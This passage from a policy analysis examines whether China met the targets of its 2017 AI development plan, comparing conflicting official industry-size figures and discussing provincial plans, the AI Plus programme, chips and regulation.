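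Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, goes further than Bartley. He describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply breakthroughs at scale. He says AGI moved from a distant research goal in 2017 to a central policy aim in 2025. His best evidence is a Beijing institute for general AI, founded in 2020 with backing from MOST and the city. Much of his other evidence is local. Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI in May 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions that December, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. The State Council's AI Plus programme followed in August 2025. This order resembles Zeng's account of the 2017 plan, in which cities moved first and the centre followed.

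Xi Jinping's remarks support both readings of the plan. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that companies should lead innovation, but in the same speech he called for overall planning of computing power, according to CSET's translation. In July, at a meeting on urban development, he complained that local officials always proposed the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" He also criticised officials who chased ambitious projects to win promotion and avoided responsibility when the projects failed. Sheehan had described a similar incentive in 2018.

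The rebuke is evidence that Beijing intended to tighten control. It is also evidence that Beijing had little control before then, since eight years after the plan China's leader was still asking why every province was doing the same thing.

### AI Plus and the 2026 Five-Year Plan

A month later the State Council issued AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. Its targets for AI devices, agents and applications are 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These look firmer than any target in the 2017 plan, but Arcesati calls them aspirational in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. She notes that some observers read the numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to focus, with sectoral and provincial plans supplying the detail.

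In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) says the central government signals demand and leaves local governments and private capital to fill in the rest. He doubts this will work this time. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest in a decade, and indebted local governments can only partly make up the difference. The fall in venture funding would matter much less if the government were paying for a blueprint.

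Provinces responded to AI Plus much as they had to the 2017 plan. Liaoning set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. China Daily's *Zhejiang cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies* reported in June 2025 that Zhejiang had a goal of one trillion yuan. That equals the State Council's 2030 target for the whole country's core AI industry, although Zhejiang's goal is for an AI "ecosystem", which is probably a wider measure. Xi's rebuke does not seem to have deterred Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, which was still bidding in December to be the country's leading AI hub, according to the city government's *Hangzhou seeks to become China's leading AI innovation hub* (2025).

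The central government has tightened control most clearly over data centres. Local governments had raced to build them to meet their own targets, often without enough electricity or customers. The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for coordinated and orderly construction. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, interprets this as the central government taking back the decision on where computing capacity goes. Data centres are a sensible place to start because officials can approve or refuse their sites and power supplies.

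By contrast, the same plan gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes and partners when they work on state-funded projects. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in the same collection that the state is changing prices rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to use. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products when governments compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because it wanted public contracts.

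## Were the 2020 and 2025 targets met?

By the government's count, China's core AI industry reached three times its target for 2025. The other milestones are harder to judge because the State Council set no number for many of them. It did set one for related industries, but officials do not seem to have published a result.

| Milestone | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2020: core industry above 150 billion yuan | Not measurable: official figures fall on both sides |
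| 2020: related industries above 1 trillion yuan | Not measurable |
| 2020: in step with the world's advanced level | Partly met |
| 2020: first ethical norms and regulations | Met |
| 2025: core industry above 400 billion yuan | Met, by the government's count |
| 2025: related industries above 5 trillion yuan | Not measurable |
| 2025: major breakthroughs in basic theory | Not measurable, and no clear example |
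| 2025: some technologies and applications world-leading | Met |
| 2025: first version of a system of laws and norms | Met |
| 2025: ability to assess and control AI safety | Assessment partly met, control not measurable |

### 150 billion yuan by 2020

In September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, said the core AI industry stood at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to triple in a year to reach the 2020 target of 150 billion. Zeng cites a similar estimate for 2019, 57 billion yuan, from a widely quoted Chinese report. Forecasts for 2020 ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, and most were far below the target.

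Four months later, Xinhua (2021) reported an estimate well above the target. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure. Xinhua did not call CAICT's figure "core", so CAICT was probably measuring something wider.

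The plan's drafters probably had the narrower industry in mind. Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) gives output of just over 70 billion yuan for 2017. A target of 150 billion makes sense for an industry of that size, but would have been odd for one on course to reach 263 billion by 2019. On the narrower reading, China probably missed the target. An official 2020 figure on the same basis as Wang's would settle the matter, but there does not seem to be one.

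### The product goals and the missing assessments

MIIT's action plan for 2018–2020 should have been easier to check, because it has goals for individual products. DigiChina's translation includes these for 2020:

- Chinese speech recognition with an average accuracy of 96% across different settings, and above 92% from five metres away
- face recognition that detects more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes and identifies more than 90% correctly
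- translation between Chinese and English with accuracy above 85%
- medical imaging systems that detect more than 95% of common diseases, with fewer than 1% false negatives
- cloud chips that perform 128 trillion 16-bit operations a second, at more than 1 trillion per watt
- smart TVs with more than 90% of the television market

Some of these targets are loosely drafted. A system with fewer than 1% false negatives finds more than 99% of cases, so the 95% goal for medical imaging is redundant. An accuracy figure for translation means little without a set of test sentences and a method of scoring them.

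Speech recognition is the only goal on the list with a reported result. In December 2019, a year ahead of schedule, the industry newspaper China Electronics News put the accuracy of Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou above 97%. It did not give the test conditions, so the figure may describe clear speech into a nearby phone, which is easier to recognize than speech across the range of settings MIIT's average covers. The article also praised Chinese AI chips but did not compare them with either of MIIT's thresholds.

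MIIT had also promised to set up a statistics system for the AI industry. The two official figures for 2019 differ by a factor of five, which suggests that the system was not working by the deadline.

The State Council's own annual and mid-term assessments of the 2017 plan do not appear to be public either, though they may exist inside the government. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how countries pursue control over AI, Tran (2026) warns that English-language evidence on Chinese finance, implementation and feedback is uneven. Chinese academics do evaluate AI policy, though not always by its results. In *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China’s Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Zang, Ding and Li scored the texts of national and provincial policies for their goals, tools and strength. They found too little coordination between goals, but their scores don't measure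 whether targets were met.

### 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025

In March 2026 the head of MIIT, Li Lecheng, said that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 1 trillion yuan set for 2030. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports an estimate from CAICT that is also above 1.2 trillion yuan. If the industry grew 40% from CAICT's 2024 total, it would have reached about 1.27 trillion yuan.

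Models make up very little of the Chinese AI industry's revenue. TechNode (2025) reported CAICT's breakdown for 2024: 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for model frameworks and 566.5 billion for applications. It attributed the growth in applications to AI-powered phones, computers and connected cars. The breakdown does not show how much of a car's price is counted as AI revenue. Without applications, the 2024 total is 341.4 billion yuan, below the 400 billion target for 2025.

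Leaving out every application is too strict, since the category presumably also includes software that does nothing but AI. MIIT's action plan had already listed connected cars, drones and smart home products as AI products in 2017, so CAICT did not invent the idea of counting devices. By CAICT's growth rates, infrastructure and models together grew by about half in 2024, and they needed only another 17% in 2025, the deadline year, to pass 400 billion. China therefore probably met the target even on this strict count, though by a much smaller margin than Li's figure suggests.

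A bigger problem is that the figures from different years may not measure the same industry. For 2023, China Electronics News put the core industry at 500 billion yuan, while *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) cites a report that gave 578.4 billion, and CAICT's growth rates imply about 729 billion. For 2024, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) claims nearly 350 billion yuan for the city and says this is half the national total. That implies a national total of about 700 billion, compared with CAICT's 908 billion.

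| Year | Billion yuan | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | MIIT, in Xinhua |
| 2019 | 263 (implied) | CAICT, in Xinhua |
| 2020 | 303 | CAICT, in Xinhua |
| 2023 | 500 | China Electronics News |
| 2023 | 578 | Yan |
| 2023 | 729 (implied) | CAICT, in TechNode |
| 2024 | 700 (implied) | Beijing Municipal Government |
| 2024 | 908 | CAICT, in TechNode |
| 2025 | more than 1,200 | MIIT, in Xinhua |

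An industry worth 51 billion yuan in 2019 would have had to grow by about 69% a year to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025. The growth rates reported with these figures are far lower: 15% for 2020, 14% for 2023, 24% for 2024 and 40% for 2025. So MIIT's 2019 figure must have left out much that its 2025 figure includes. On the 2019 basis, reaching even 400 billion by 2025 would have required 41% annual growth. The "met" in the first table is therefore correct by the government's current measure, but perhaps not by the one it used in 2020.

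MIIT also has an interest in whether the targets were met, because it promotes the industry that it and its institute measure. The figures may still be accurate, but no one was required to decide what counted as part of the industry before the results came in.

### No figure for related industries

*China’s AI-related industries to exceed over 1 trln by 2020* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2018) repeated the target of 1 trillion yuan for related industries by 2020. Officials do not seem to have published a result for that target or for the 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan.

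Several larger figures cover broad sectors or an unspecified market, so they are weak candidates. An MIIT vice-minister, quoted by 王, 孙 and 唐 (2025) in *2025年人工智能核心产业规模有望破万亿元*, put value added in the "three new" economy at more than 24 trillion yuan. This economy covers new industries, new kinds of business and new business models, with AI as one example. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the core digital industries at 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, of which 4.8 trillion is the manufacture of digital products. Yan gives a "market size" of 14.4 trillion for 2023, about 25 times the core industry figure in the same report, without explaining which market it is.

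Any of these would easily exceed 5 trillion yuan, but none measures the business that AI creates in other sectors. Value added also differs from the revenue that CAICT counts, because it excludes the cost of a firm's inputs.

### Theory and technology

The State Council wanted China's overall AI technology and applications to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020. In September 2020, Wang called China's image and voice recognition world-class, a defensible claim because Chinese firms were strong in both. But China was weaker in language technology, as the surprise at ChatGPT two years later showed, so the target was only partly met.

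The plan does not say how to judge whether its 2025 goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory was met. A good candidate for such a breakthrough is DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) describes it as the most widely used algorithm for training large language models by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. This saves computing power because older methods usually need a second model to estimate how well the first one should do.

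That invention is influential, but it is more a training method than a piece of basic theory. CAICT's report acknowledges that very large models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Ant Group brought no leap comparable to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering. Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) cites a Chinese institute's finding that China holds 60% of the world's AI patents, but a patent count measures the volume of inventions, most of which are not theoretical breakthroughs.

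The State Council also wanted some technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and the evidence that this happened is stronger. Li said that China ranked first worldwide in downloads of open-source AI models over the previous year. Chinese companies are also fairly close to the largest American ones in usage. CAICT cites company figures for October 2025 in which ByteDance's cloud business processed 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, against 42 trillion at Google. Open models alone are probably enough to meet the target, because it required a lead in only some technologies.

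### Rules and safety

The first ethical norms were ready in time for the 2020 target. In June 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance published eight non-binding principles for responsible AI.

Binding rules followed in March 2022 with a regulation on the algorithms that recommend content online, according to a timeline of Chinese AI policy by JST, Japan's science and technology agency. The internet regulator and three other agencies required companies to register these algorithms, be open about how they work and keep people involved. Rules on generative AI came in 2023. By December 2025, more than 700 generative AI products had completed the regulator's filing procedure, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). These rules come from government agencies rather than the legislature, but they are in use, which is enough for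 a "first version" of a system.

The safety goal covers both assessing AI systems and controlling them. For assessment, CAICT has built a safety benchmark for large models, and the filing procedure gives the regulator a record of products on the market. But CAICT's own report, published in January 2026, describes safety governance as still moving from theory into practice. For control, the number of filings does not show whether officials could contain a dangerous system, which would become clear only through an incident or a published exercise.

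### How far off 2030 is

China reached its 2030 goal for the core AI industry five years early, but it is further from its goal of leading the world overall. Using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Chen (2026) wrote in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* that Chinese developers had produced seven of the 28 highest-ranked large language models in March 2026, second only to the United States. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in the top three places.

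Chips are probably the harder problem. In January 2026, eight Chinese government departments set a goal of a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026). This goal suggests that the supply was not yet secure. Arcesati expected the new Five-Year Plan to direct massive support to semiconductors.

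There is evidence of progress in AI chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated, according to Global Times, that Chinese AI chips had more than half of the country's data-centre market in late 2024. In CAICT's tests, DeepSeek's R1 model gave answers about as accurate on some domestic chips as on Nvidia's H800, but the tests don't show how fast the chips are or how well they would train a new model. CAICT's own examples of training on the largest scale are American, including a cluster of 230,000 Nvidia chips at Elon Musk's xAI and a planned successor that would start with 550,000.

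Whether China is already the "main" innovation centre depends partly on the translation. It has a good claim to be a major centre now, but it would have to overtake the United States within about four years to be the leading one.

### Did the plan cause the growth?

The industry might have grown as much without the plan. The reported growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, at least seven years after the plan came out and soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide boom. Infrastructure accounted for about three fifths of the Chinese industry's growth in 2024. CAICT quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by 11 large cloud companies around the world would rise by 56% in 2025. Firms selling computing equipment were likely to do well in those years under almost any government plan.

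Zeng credits market forces, above all profit-seeking private entrepreneurs. Besides the early provincial plans, he cites the private internet companies that led the work, and digital payments and bike-sharing, which grew without state instructions or money. These examples make his explanation plausible but do not test it, because a plan can speed up an industry it did not start. He was also writing in 2020, before most of the growth that met the 2025 target.

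Researchers usually isolate a policy's effect by comparing places with and without it, before and after it begins. That is difficult here because the State Council addressed every province on the same day. A researcher could use the dates of the provincial plans instead, but the provinces chose those dates themselves. The dates also don't cleanly separate places with an AI policy from places without one. Khanal and colleagues date the city of Beijing's long-term plan to 2023, but Zeng lists targets that the city had already set for 2020. A researcher who treated Beijing as having no plan until 2023 would credit the market with growth that policy may have helped.

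Better evidence would come from a rule that helped some firms and excluded others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For instance, if a local AI subsidy had a limit on firm size, a researcher could compare firms just above the limit with firms just below it. This would measure the effect of that subsidy, but the effect of the State Council's endorsement would be harder to measure because officials and investors across the country heard about it at the same time.
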